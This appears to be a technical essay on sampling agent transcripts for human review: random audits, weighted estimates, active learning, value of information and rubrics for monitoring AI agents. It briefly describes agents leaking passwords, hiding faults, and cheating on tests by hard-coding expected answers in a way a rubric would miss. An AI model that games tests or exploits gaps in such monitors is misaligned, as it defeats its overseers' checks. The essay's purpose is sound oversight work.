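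A more convincing test would choose half of those 80 reviews by information gain and half at random, train a model on each half, and see which model predicts the 20 random verdicts better. But 20 verdicts are too few for this. An accuracy of 80% measured on 20 transcripts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the company would notice only a very large advantage.

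## Estimating how often faults occur and finding the rare ones

The company may want to estimate how common serious faults are in its log, or to find the runs that contain them, rather than to train a model. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 transcripts are seriously faulty. If reviewers read 100 transcripts chosen at random, each faulty one has a 1% chance of being included, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about $1-0.99^{10}$, or 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,600 reviews, more than 1,000 hours of reading.

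A targeted search does much better if the company has some idea where to look. Suppose a monitor, an AI model that flags suspicious transcripts for people to review, has flagged 500 runs, including 8 of the 10 faulty ones. Then 100 reviews drawn at random from the flagged runs have an 83% chance of including at least one faulty run. But the reviewers have read none of the other 9,500 transcripts, so the company can't estimate how many faults those contain. With 100 reviews drawn at random from the whole log, it could put an upper limit on the overall fault rate, even if the reviewers found no faults.

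Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in tests of AI agents. *Evaluating More with Less* compares fourteen ways of choosing which benchmark tasks to run, and none was best both at estimating an agent's success rate and at exposing its failures. When only one fifth of the tasks could be run, sorting tasks into categories and taking one from each in turn gave the most accurate estimates on five of the ten benchmarks. Having a language model rate each task's difficulty and running the hardest first was better for exposing failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, 53.0% of the tasks picked this way exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random. Failures were common in that test, though, and random sampling falls much further behind targeted selection when only one run in a thousand has a serious fault.

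*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Spreading a budget over many items with few trials each can be the best way to estimate an agent's average accuracy, but concentrating the budget works better for finding rare and serious failures. The paper also weights each failure by its consequences rather than simply counting faults.

### What a clean random audit can rule out

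In a random audit, people review transcripts chosen at random with known probabilities, regardless of any score a model has given them. In the simplest kind, every transcript has the same chance of being chosen. Reviewing the latest 100 runs would not be a random audit, because those runs may differ from the rest in ways nobody has noticed.

Suppose the company audits 100 transcripts and every verdict is "acceptable". If a fraction $p$ of the log were faulty, the chance of such a clean result would be about $(1-p)^{100}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

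$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 2.95\%.$$

So the company can say that the fault rate is probably below 3%. That still allows for almost 300 faulty transcripts, and if only 10 are faulty, the limit is about thirty times the true rate. The limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ clean reviews, so it rises as the audit shrinks, to 5.8% after 50 clean reviews and 13.9% after 20.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) planned a check of agent transcripts for flaws in the tests, and allowed for reviewers missing some. If reviewers caught every flaw, 59 clean transcripts would rule out a flaw rate of 5%. Assuming that they catch 80% raises the number to about 75. On the same assumption, the company's upper limit after 100 clean reviews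 is 3.7% rather than 3%.

### Why targeted reviews need weights

Now suppose the log has more faults. The monitor has flagged 500 transcripts and left 9,500 unflagged, and the company draws 50 at random from each group. Reviewers find 10 faults in the flagged sample and 1 in the unflagged sample.

The raw rate is 11 faults in 100 reviews, or 11%. This is a badly wrong estimate for the whole log, because half the reviews went to flagged transcripts, which make up only 5% of it. The correction uses each transcript's *inclusion probability*, its chance of being reviewed under the company's plan. A flagged transcript had a 50 in 500 chance, so each one reviewed represents 10 flagged transcripts. An unflagged transcript had a 50 in 9,500 chance, so each one reviewed represents 190 unflagged transcripts.

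| Group | Transcripts | Reviews | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 50 | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Whole log | 10,000 | 100 | 11 | | 290 |

The weighted estimate is 290 faults, or 2.9%, about a quarter of the raw rate. Statisticians call this method Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. By this estimate, about two thirds of the faults are probably in the unflagged part of the log, although reviewers found ten of their eleven faults in the flagged part.

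That conclusion rests on one transcript. If the reviewers had drawn a different run and found no unflagged fault, the estimate would have been 1.0%, and with two unflagged faults it would have been 4.8%. Even if 190 unflagged runs were faulty, a sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time. An exact 95% interval for 1 fault in 50 runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the unflagged group could contain between about 5 and 1,000 faults. The usual formula gives the overall estimate a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and subtracting twice that produces a lower limit below zero, which is impossible. The company should therefore report the exact interval for the unflagged group beside the 2.9%.

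Mohl and colleagues had the same problem with real transcripts. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. For one kind of flaw, unclear instructions about answer format, reviewers confirmed 20 cases, and one of the AI scanners had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. After weighting, the estimated share of these flaws that the scanner caught fell to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because each missed case came from a large unflagged group and so represented many others.

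Weighting removes the bias from an uneven sample, but the estimate can still be less precise than one from an even sample. If the true rate is 2.9%, 100 reviews spread evenly over the log would have a standard error of 1.7 points, slightly lower than the 1.9 points from the split sample. But they would find only about 3 faults instead of 11.

### Correcting a model's predictions

So far the company has used the monitor only to sort transcripts into two groups. It could also use a model's fault prediction for every transcript in the log. If those predictions add up to 400 faults, the estimated fault rate is 4%, but nobody knows how far off that estimate is.

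*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of human labels to measure the model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model's estimate. Suppose the model estimates that 4% of all transcripts contain faults. On 100 random transcripts, its predictions add up to 4.4 faults, but reviewers find 3. The model overpredicts by 1.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.6%. The paper calls the correction the "rectifier" and traces the formula to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling.

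Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend the method to reviews with unequal chances. Let $f_i$ be the prediction for transcript $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if a reviewer would call it faulty and 0 otherwise. The company reviews it with probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the review takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated fault rate is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-f_i)\right].$$

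Every transcript contributes its prediction, and a reviewed transcript also contributes its prediction error multiplied by the number of transcripts it represents. The average value of $\xi_i$ is $\pi_i$, so $\xi_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 and the bracket averages $f_i+(Y_i-f_i)=Y_i$. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the company might draw equals the true rate, however poor the predictions are. This requires that every $\pi_i$ is above zero and that the verdict on a transcript has not influenced its prediction.

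The second condition is easy to break. If the company trains the model on its 100 verdicts and then measures the model's error on the same 100, the error will look too small. In tests on housing prices, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to divide the verdicts into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. Song and colleagues also warn of bias when labels are missing for reasons related to the answer. For example, if reviewers abandon the most confusing transcripts, and those are more often faulty, neither weighting nor predictions will fix the estimate.

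#### When predictions make things worse

Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. When transcripts are sampled uniformly for review, the variance of the estimate depends on how much the prediction errors $Y_i-f_i$ vary, so predictions help only if these errors vary less than the verdicts $Y_i$ do. This is hard to achieve when faults are rare.

In the log from the estimate above, 20% of the 500 flagged transcripts and 2% of the others are faulty. If the company predicts 1 (faulty) for every flagged transcript and 0 for every other, it is wrong about 400 flagged transcripts and 190 unflagged ones. With 100 evenly drawn reviews, using these predictions raises the standard error of the estimated fault rate from 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. If the company instead predicts 0.20 for flagged transcripts and 0.02 for the rest, the standard error is 1.6 points, slightly lower than without predictions.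 A monitor like this one could therefore be useful for finding faults but save only about 5% of the reviews needed to estimate how often they occur.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses the danger by multiplying the predictions by a weight $\lambda$ between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which uses them in full. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. For the crude flags in the example, the best weight is 0.18, the difference between the fault rates of flagged and unflagged transcripts.

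### Reviewing where the model's error is largest

The company can also choose the probabilities $\pi_i$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose it makes a separate random draw for each transcript. The variance of $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is then $1/\pi_i-1$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i-f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right).$$

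The probabilities must add up to the budget of 100 reviews. Raising $\pi_i$ by a tiny amount lowers the sum by $(Y_i-f_i)^2/\pi_i^2$ times that amount. If this ratio were higher for one transcript than for another, the company could lower the sum by moving probability from the second to the first. At the best allocation the ratio is therefore the same for every transcript, so $\pi_i$ is proportional to $|Y_i-f_i|$, the size of the model's error.

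Nobody knows that error before the review, so the best usable rule replaces it with the error expected from what the selector can observe, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(Y_i-f_i)^2\mid X_i]}$, where $X_i$ stands for those observations. If the model's fault probabilities are accurate, a transcript with probability $p$ has an expected error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, 0.3 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.1 when it is 1%.

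This method resembles uncertainty sampling, but even transcripts with confident predictions have some chance of review. Unlike a search for faults, it ranks a transcript with a 90% predicted chance of a fault no higher than one with a 10% chance, because the two predictions are equally uncertain.

Under this rule, each of the company's flagged transcripts is about three times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one, because the expected errors are 0.40 and 0.14 respectively. But there are nineteen times as many unflagged transcripts, so the best plan for estimating the rate is to review about 13 flagged transcripts and 87 unflagged ones.

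Very small review probabilities can distort the estimate. Suppose the model assigns a run almost no chance of being faulty, and the rule gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of review. If the run is reviewed and found faulty, that verdict adds almost 10,000 faults to the estimate, in a log of 10,000 transcripts. Zrnic and Candès prevent this by mixing their rule with one that gives every transcript the same chance of review. If the two rules have equal weight, every transcript has at least a 0.5% chance, and no verdict can add more than 200 faults. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes the same precaution in sampling for rare failures of language models.

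Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that ordinary random sampling would need. That comparison is with an estimate that uses no model, and their data came from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, not from searches for one fault in a thousand. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the method can give noisy estimates and wide intervals when a model misjudges its own uncertainty. The additional gain from unequal probabilities may also be small. In the calculations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the largest reduction in human reviews was 12.9%, which occurred when an AI judge predicted people's ratings well in one half of the material and badly in the other.

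Separate draws are also inconvenient in practice because the number of reviews is 100 only on average and could easily be 85 or 115. Drawing a fixed number from each group avoids this.

### Two tests with small budgets

Two papers from 2026 test estimates based on at most a few hundred human labels. Neither studies agent transcripts, but both use labeling budgets close to the company's.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely an AI judge's scores follow people's scores. The method draws 20 random candidate sets and, because the human scores are missing, compares the judge's scores with those of other AI models. It picks the set in which the judge agrees with those models about as much as it does across the full collection, and people score only that set.

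Tests of Metric Match used budgets of 5 to 50 items out of 300, in 75 combinations of judge model and human ratings, with 40 trials of each. The baselines were random selection, an even spread over the judge's scores, and a random sample with a correction for bias. Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy. Its average error was lower in 83.8% of comparisons. But a company that makes its estimate once gets the result of a single trial. In single trials, Metric Match beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels the two were about even.

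Unell and colleagues give up unbiased estimates, arguing that with few labels these can be too noisy to use. That may be sensible for checking whether a monitor broadly agrees with reviewers. But the method doesn't produce a fault rate, or the inclusion probabilities that the company would need to calculate one from the same reviews.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) keeps the weighted correction but changes its inputs. A language model that sorts texts into categories can report either its top choice alone, called a hard label, or a probability for each category. Wang and Li compared the two using three models and three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 texts each. For human labels, they used 500 judgments on 100 news sentences, plus labels for 300 online comments and 450 protest reports. They estimated how categories vary with other facts, such as how much more common hate speech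 is on one platform than another. The company's equivalent would be the difference in fault rates between two agents.

When the model's output was used directly as the prediction, probabilities gave 3.40% to 20.80% less error than hard labels. The reduction was only 0.57% to 4.08% with a second method, which first trained a small model on the human labels to improve the predictions. Probabilities had lower error in all nine comparisons under each method.

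A more informative baseline is the human labels alone, without any AI output. On the comments and the protest reports, direct correction with hard labels did worse than this baseline for all three models. Even with probabilities, it did worse on the comments for two of the three models. The second method beat the baseline every time, with either probabilities or hard labels. The lesson for the company is to store the monitor's probabilities as well as its flags, and to test whether the probabilities help before relying on them.

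### Dividing one budget

The simplest division keeps random and targeted reviews separate, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does with its audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, sampled at random within groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Other audits target returns that look likely to owe more. The IRS also uses the random audits to train the model that picks suspicious returns, but it leaves the targeted audits out of its estimate of unpaid tax. Keeping the two separate is easy to explain and hard to get wrong. However, the random audits mostly examine honest taxpayers, just as most of the company's random reviews would examine sound runs.

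Reviewers can use a monitor or simple signs to choose which transcripts to search. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps.

A pooled design weights every verdict and uses it both to estimate how often faults occur and to find the rare ones. The table shows what different splits would achieve if 20% of flagged and 2% of unflagged transcripts were faulty.

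| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Faults found on average | Standard error of the rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 87 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 | No estimate |

Increasing flagged reviews from 13 to 50 more than doubles the faults found and reduces precision by only 0.4 points. Increasing them to 80 reduces precision much more, and the loss may not be visible. Two times out of three, the 20 unflagged reviews would find no faults, and the usual formula would then give an uncertainty of zero for 95% of the log. The 13.9% upper limit would be the right figure to report for that part.

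Henderson and colleagues tested ways to choose tax returns for audit, using IRS records from 2006 to 2014. One approach selects most returns by highest predicted underpayment and a small share at random, then uses a model to estimate total underpayment. It recovered a lot of money, but its estimates of the total were substantially biased when no returns were selected at random. Even a small random share greatly reduced the bias, though it was not guaranteed to remove it. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted risk, picks riskier groups more often, and draws at random within each group. It can also take some top-ranked returns with certainty. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the results can be weighted to give an unbiased estimate of the total, although these estimates varied more than the model-based ones. A single setting shifts the method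 between finding more underpayment and estimating the total more precisely.

In a simple version, the company could review the 40 most suspicious transcripts and draw the other 60 at random from the remaining 9,960. Each of the 60 would then represent 166 transcripts in the estimate. The first 40 would each count once and add no sampling error, because they are certain to be reviewed. Using groups also protects the estimate when a model's scores are poorly calibrated, according to *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026).

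The number of transcripts the company should review at random depends on the fault rate it needs to rule out. To rule out a rate of 5%, it needs 59 random reviews that find no faults, or about 75 if reviewers catch only 80% of faults. That leaves between 25 and 41 reviews for the search. A single fault among the 59 would raise the upper limit on the fault rate to about 8%. To rule out a rate of 1%, the company would need 299 reviews that find no faults, which would take 120 hours, and it has only 40. In that case it would do better to keep a small random audit and spend the rest of its time on the search. The small audit can still expose a common fault that the monitor misses, and it may deter agents from hiding faults.

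## Saying what overseers care about

Information gain is always about something, and the formula doesn't specify what. Suppose every transcript contains a random 128-bit session number. A reviewer who reads it gains 128 bits of information that nobody wants. Questions about the overseer's standard can be just as trivial. If the company has no idea whether she prefers dates written day first or month first, a clear answer yields 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can yield. A selector that only counts bits would therefore rank a yes-or-no question about deleted files no higher than this one.

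The selector therefore needs a definition of relevance. Information could count as relevant if it bears on particular predictions, if it would improve a particular decision, or if it meets a written rubric. Any of these definitions would exclude the session number, but they differ greatly in how they treat the dates and the rare serious faults.

### Information about chosen predictions

*Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (MacKay, 1992) describes three criteria for choosing data, which measure the information gained about different things. One measures the information gained about all of a model's parameters, which is the quantity BALD computes. Another, the mean marginal information gain, measures the average information gained about the model's predictions on a fixed set of cases. For the company, those cases could be the 9,900 transcripts that nobody will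 read.

The idea received little attention for three decades. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, developed a version that replaces the fixed set with a distribution of target cases. They call it expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) credits MacKay with the original. Let $Y$ be the verdict on a candidate transcript $x$, and let $Y_*$ be the verdict on a transcript $x_*$ drawn at random from those the company wants to predict. Then

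$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\!\left[H(Y_*) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[H(Y_*\mid Y)\right]\right].$$

This is the amount by which a verdict on $x$ should reduce uncertainty about the verdict on a random target.

Suppose the company doesn't know whether the overseer objects to harmless edits outside the task, which occur in 2,000 of its 10,000 transcripts. Nor does it know whether she objects to temporary files with French names, which occur in 3. In both cases a reviewer would answer "bad" with probability 0.9 if the overseer objects and 0.1 if she doesn't. One review of either kind gives 0.53 bits about her standard, so BALD ranks them equally. But a verdict on one transcript also gives 0.32 bits about the verdict on another of the same kind, and nothing about unrelated transcripts. Averaged over all 10,000 transcripts, that is 0.064 bits for the harmless edit and 0.0001 bits for the French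 file name.

The best argument for EPIG is that BALD can do very badly because it has no target. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example in which a model has to predict an unknown curve between 0 and 1 from measurements at $M$, $2M$ and so on up to $M^2$. As $M$ grows, the measurements' information about the whole curve goes to infinity, while their information about the stretch between 0 and 1 goes to zero. Each measurement reveals a new part of the curve but almost nothing about the part the model has to predict. A log full of strange, unrelated runs could have the same effect, because each review would teach the model only about that run.

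Experiments showed the same problem. On a simple two-class problem with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random choice, and it got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more outliers. EPIG did not have this problem. In another test, a model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the other eight could only be labelled "neither". EPIG beat both BALD and random choice, and its advantage over BALD was much larger than on a pool without irrelevant digits. It still did well when the researchers drew the targets from the pool itself, without using any knowledge of the real task. The company could likewise use a random sample of its log as the targets.

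EPIG takes more computation than BALD, but with an ensemble the difference is modest, because each model makes one prediction per transcript and the rest is arithmetic on pairs of predictions. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes the gain without an ensemble, using a pretrained model for tables of data that learns from examples in its input. The method adds the candidate to those examples with each possible label in turn and measures how the target predictions change. The gain is zero exactly when no possible label would change the predictions. The company could try this with a language model and a list of past verdicts, but 10,000 candidates, two possible verdicts and 100 targets would require 2 million predictions, so it would have to shortlist the candidates first.

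EPIG values a question by how many verdicts it affects and counts every verdict the same, so a question about date formats can outrank one about serious behaviour. Suppose reviewers mark down transcripts whose dates are in the wrong format, and half the log contains dates. If the other probabilities stay the same, a review that helps to settle the format is worth 0.16 bits, more than twice as much as the one about edits. A review that helps to settle whether a serious behaviour is acceptable is worth only 0.0003 bits if 10 transcripts show that behaviour.

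The company can change this by choosing different targets. Bickford Smith and colleagues allow a target distribution that differs from the pool, so half the targets could be runs that handled payments, even if those make up 1% of the log. The company could also apply EPIG only to predictions of "serious fault" verdicts, which would remove the dates altogether. Both options are sensible, but they require the company to already know which runs and faults matter.

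### Information that would change a decision

Value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper, measures relevance by what the overseer will do. Let $a$ be an action open to her, such as keeping an agent in service, and let $U(a,\theta)$ be the payoff from that action if the facts are $\theta$. The value of learning the verdict $Y$ before she acts is

$$\text{VOI}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{Y}\!\left[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta)\mid Y\right]\right] - \max_{a}\mathbb{E}\left[U(a,\theta)\right].$$

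The first term is the expected payoff if she chooses after seeing the verdict, and the second is the expected payoff if she chooses now.

Suppose deploying an agent is worth 5 if it is sound and −95 if it has a certain fault, and the chance of the fault is 2%. Not deploying it is worth 0. An overseer who has to choose now should deploy, for an expected value of $0.98\times5-0.02\times95=3$. If she could first find out for certain whether the fault exists, she would deploy only a sound agent, for an expected value of $0.98\times5=4.9$. Finding out is therefore worth 1.9, although it resolves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty.

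By comparison, if the right date format is worth 0.01 more than the wrong one, knowing which is right adds 0.005, because a guess is right half the time. The table also shows the value of settling the fault question at two higher probabilities.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Bits from a certain answer | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the fault? | 2% | 0.14 | 1.9 |
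| Does the agent have the fault? | 5% | 0.29 | 4.75 |
| Does the agent have the fault? | 50% | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Does the overseer prefer dates day first? | 50% | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The value of an answer is highest at 5%, because deploying and not deploying have the same expected payoff there. At 50% the overseer would already refuse to deploy, so an answer could help only by showing that the agent is sound. A selector that maximized uncertainty would look for the wrong cases, because uncertainty is greatest at 50%.

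Real reviews seldom give certain answers. If a review catches the fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, its value falls from 1.9 to 1.52. If it also raises a false alarm on 40% of sound agents, its value is zero, because an alarm would raise the probability of the fault from 2% to only 3.9%, still below the 5% threshold. The overseer would deploy whatever the verdict, even though it carries about 0.01 bits of information about the fault.

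If two such reviews have independent errors and both raise an alarm, the probability of the fault rises to 7.5%, and the overseer should not deploy. The pair is therefore worth 0.43, although each review alone is worth nothing. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee does not apply to value of information, and a selector that evaluates only the next review would stop too soon.

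I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will lead to a better decision. Value of information therefore excludes noise and trivia without a separate rule for either. But someone has to supply the payoffs, the probabilities and the list of possible actions. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance by intuition, and using the lower figure would cut the value in the example from 1.9 to 0.19.

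Leaving an action off the list can cause more trouble than getting the numbers wrong. Suppose the company lists only "keep the agent" and "withdraw the agent", and a transcript shows that one customer's password leaked. One leak may not justify withdrawing the agent, so the calculated value of reviewing that transcript is close to zero. But the company would want to warn the customer, and the calculated value would have been high if that action had been on the list. Plain information gain doesn't require a list of actions, so it has an advantage when the company does not yet know what decisions it will use its reviews to make.

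#### Questions to ask after an AI has given its view

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply the same reasoning to the questions a reviewer answers about a single document. An AI first scores the document on every factor in a fixed list. The selector then picks a few factors for a person to assess, and a statistical model combines all the scores into a prediction of the final judgement. Under a linear model with squared error, the value of asking a person about factor $j$ alone is

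$$R_j = \beta_j^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp}).$$

Here $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the person's score that the AI's scores fail to predict, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly that part affects the final judgement. A factor is worth a person's time only if it has unexplained variation and that variation affects the final judgement. If an AI always scores two points too high, the model can subtract the two points, which leaves no unexplained variation. The size of the gap between the AI's and the person's scores is therefore a poor guide to which factors a person should score.

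Tan and colleagues tested this on peer review, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. They divided each assessment into ten aspects and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave. When they asked GPT-5-mini for a score directly, it was off by about 1.87 points on a ten-point scale, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. A linear model that combined the AI's scores with people's views on just three aspects had an average error of 0.475 points, compared with 0.481 when using people's views on all ten. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed form asking about those three would have done equally well.

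More obvious rules did badly. When the rule could choose two aspects, asking about those on which the AI and the person seemed most likely to disagree increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 points. Ranking the aspects by $\beta_j$ alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. No reviewer answered the selected questions. A language model extracted the "human" scores from old reviews, and those same reviews supplied the final score that the method had to predict. When the researchers used one reviewer's answers to predict the average score of the others, three aspects still recovered 89% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves time, because someone who answers three questions about a paper still has to read it. A reviewer would also have to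 read a long transcript before answering questions about it.

The selection rule never selected ethics and societal impact. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so its scores hardly varied, and a formula based on variance gives such a factor almost no weight. The same thing can happen with an agent's log.

| Factor | Effect on the verdict ($\beta$) | Variance the AI leaves unexplained | Value of asking |
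|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent keep to its task? | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Did the code work? | 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Was the final report clear? | 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Did the agent expose private data? | 5 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Exposed private data has the largest effect on the verdict but ranks last, below the clarity of the report. If its effect were set to 100, it would rank first, with a value of 20. But a selector that relies on past verdicts would need enough cases of exposed data to estimate how much they matter, and such cases are rare.

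### A written rubric

An overseer can also write down what she is looking for. Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts made by the research organisation Transluce, can turn a rough description such as "cheating" into a rubric. A language model samples transcripts and drafts a decision procedure, then asks her about unclear cases and revises the draft until she is satisfied. She can also label transcripts that the rubric got wrong, and the model rewrites the rubric to correct those errors. Another language model, the judge, applies the finished rubric to every transcript. Users can require the judge to cite the passages it relied on, so a reviewer can go straight to them.

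Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the replacement, in which a coding agent writes a short program for the whole analysis. One step might select 100 transcripts, the next might ask a language model whether each agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a third might group the failures by cause. Users can read each step and can require their approval before it runs. The rubric becomes one instruction in a larger plan, but someone still has to check that the instruction describes what the overseer wants.

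Rubrics work best for faults that are rare and easy to describe. Overseers can write "The agent sent a password to anyone outside the company" without specifying a payoff or probability, and a judge can apply it to all 10,000 transcripts even if only one matches. Colleagues can read the rubric and object to it, which is much harder to do with the weights of a trained model.

Rubrics are weaker where a familiar word covers behaviour that nobody has fully described. Suppose an overseer wants to find agents that cheat on software tests. Her rubric asks whether the agent changed a test file, whether the task called for that, and whether a failing test then passed. An agent could instead leave the test file alone and write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Almost anyone who read the run would call this cheating, but the rubric would mark it as sound until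 the overseer had seen such a run and added a fourth question.

### Overseers who disagree or change their minds

The discussion so far has assumed one overseer with one standard. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025), of Transluce, said that people find it hard to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, and reviewers in one study agreed only moderately about how risky agents' behaviour was. Written criteria can hide such differences. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks on a language model's lists of well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to leave Nike out if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. Both received the same check, a search for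 the hash character, and it matched only one person's grades.

A selector can mistake disagreement between overseers for noise. Suppose the company has two overseers, one who always objects to harmless edits outside the task and one who never does, and it pools their verdicts. After enough reviews, the model predicts that such edits will be judged "bad" half the time, regardless of anything else. The calculated information gain drops to zero, so the selector stops sending transcripts with these edits, even though the two overseers ought to discuss them. Recording who gave each verdict prevents this mistake, but the company still has to decide whose view prevails.

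One person's criteria can also change. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Their participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also found out what their criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria as they went on. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

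The study was small, the outputs were a few lines long, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs and new outputs would prompt further changes. They compare this to courts, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. Drift seems likely to be worse with agent transcripts, which are much longer and more varied than lists of names from tweets.

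The formula for information gain assumes that $\theta$, the overseer's standard, stays the same while the company learns about it. If she changes her mind after 30 reviews, the model will fit one standard to verdicts that came from two. Repeating all 30 reviews would take 12 of the company's 40 hours. Repeating five would take two hours and might be enough to reveal a large change, provided that she doesn't remember her earlier verdicts and repeat them to be consistent. If she became stricter because she learned what an edit did to a customer's data, her later verdicts are the better guide.

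### The circularity argument

An objection to learned selectors is that they can influence the criteria they are meant to model. Criteria drift means that what the overseer cares about depends partly on what she has read, and the selector chooses what she reads using its model of what she cares about.

1. To choose transcripts well, a selector needs a model of the overseer's concerns.
2. It learns that model from verdicts.
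3. Reviewers give verdicts only on transcripts that the selector chose with an earlier version of the model.
4. If the earlier version lacked some concern, the selector had no reason to choose the transcripts that would reveal it.

If none of the standards in the model includes an objection to agents that share passwords, the company's reviews will not add one, however many it carries out, because they only help show which of those standards is right. MacKay gave a general form of this warning in 1992, when he wrote that all his criteria depend on the assumption that the hypothesis space is correct, and that this might prove to be their main weakness.

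The argument applies whichever definition of relevance the selector uses. EPIG requires predictions of verdicts, value of information requires payoffs, and a rubric requires an author who has thought of the fault. But the selector can also model the overseer's concerns without verdicts, which limits what the argument proves. The overseer can state some concerns in advance, and a language model can already predict a good deal of what people object to.

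The fourth premise is also too strong. A reviewer reads a whole run, and may notice a shared password in a transcript that the selector chose because of a suspicious edit. Such accidental discoveries are fairly likely when the unknown fault occurs in the same runs as known ones. They are unlikely when the fault occurs only in runs that look routine, and they don't help if the review form has no space for a fault outside the listed categories.

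The remaining risk depends on how closed the loop is between the selector and the reviewers. If the selector chooses all 100 transcripts, learns only from the reviewers' verdicts on them, and offers reviewers a fixed list of faults, all four premises are close to true. The company can make any of them false, though doing so has some downside.

#### Reserving random reviews

Random reviews make the third premise false, because the model has no influence on them. One batch of 20 would probably miss password sharing that occurs in 200 of 10,000 transcripts, but the company could review a new batch every month. If password sharing stays equally common, the chance of finding at least one case reaches 91% after six months and 120 random reviews. For a fault in only 10 of every 10,000 transcripts, the chance is 11%. Random reviews would therefore take months to reveal common faults that the model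 misses, but could take years to reveal rare ones.

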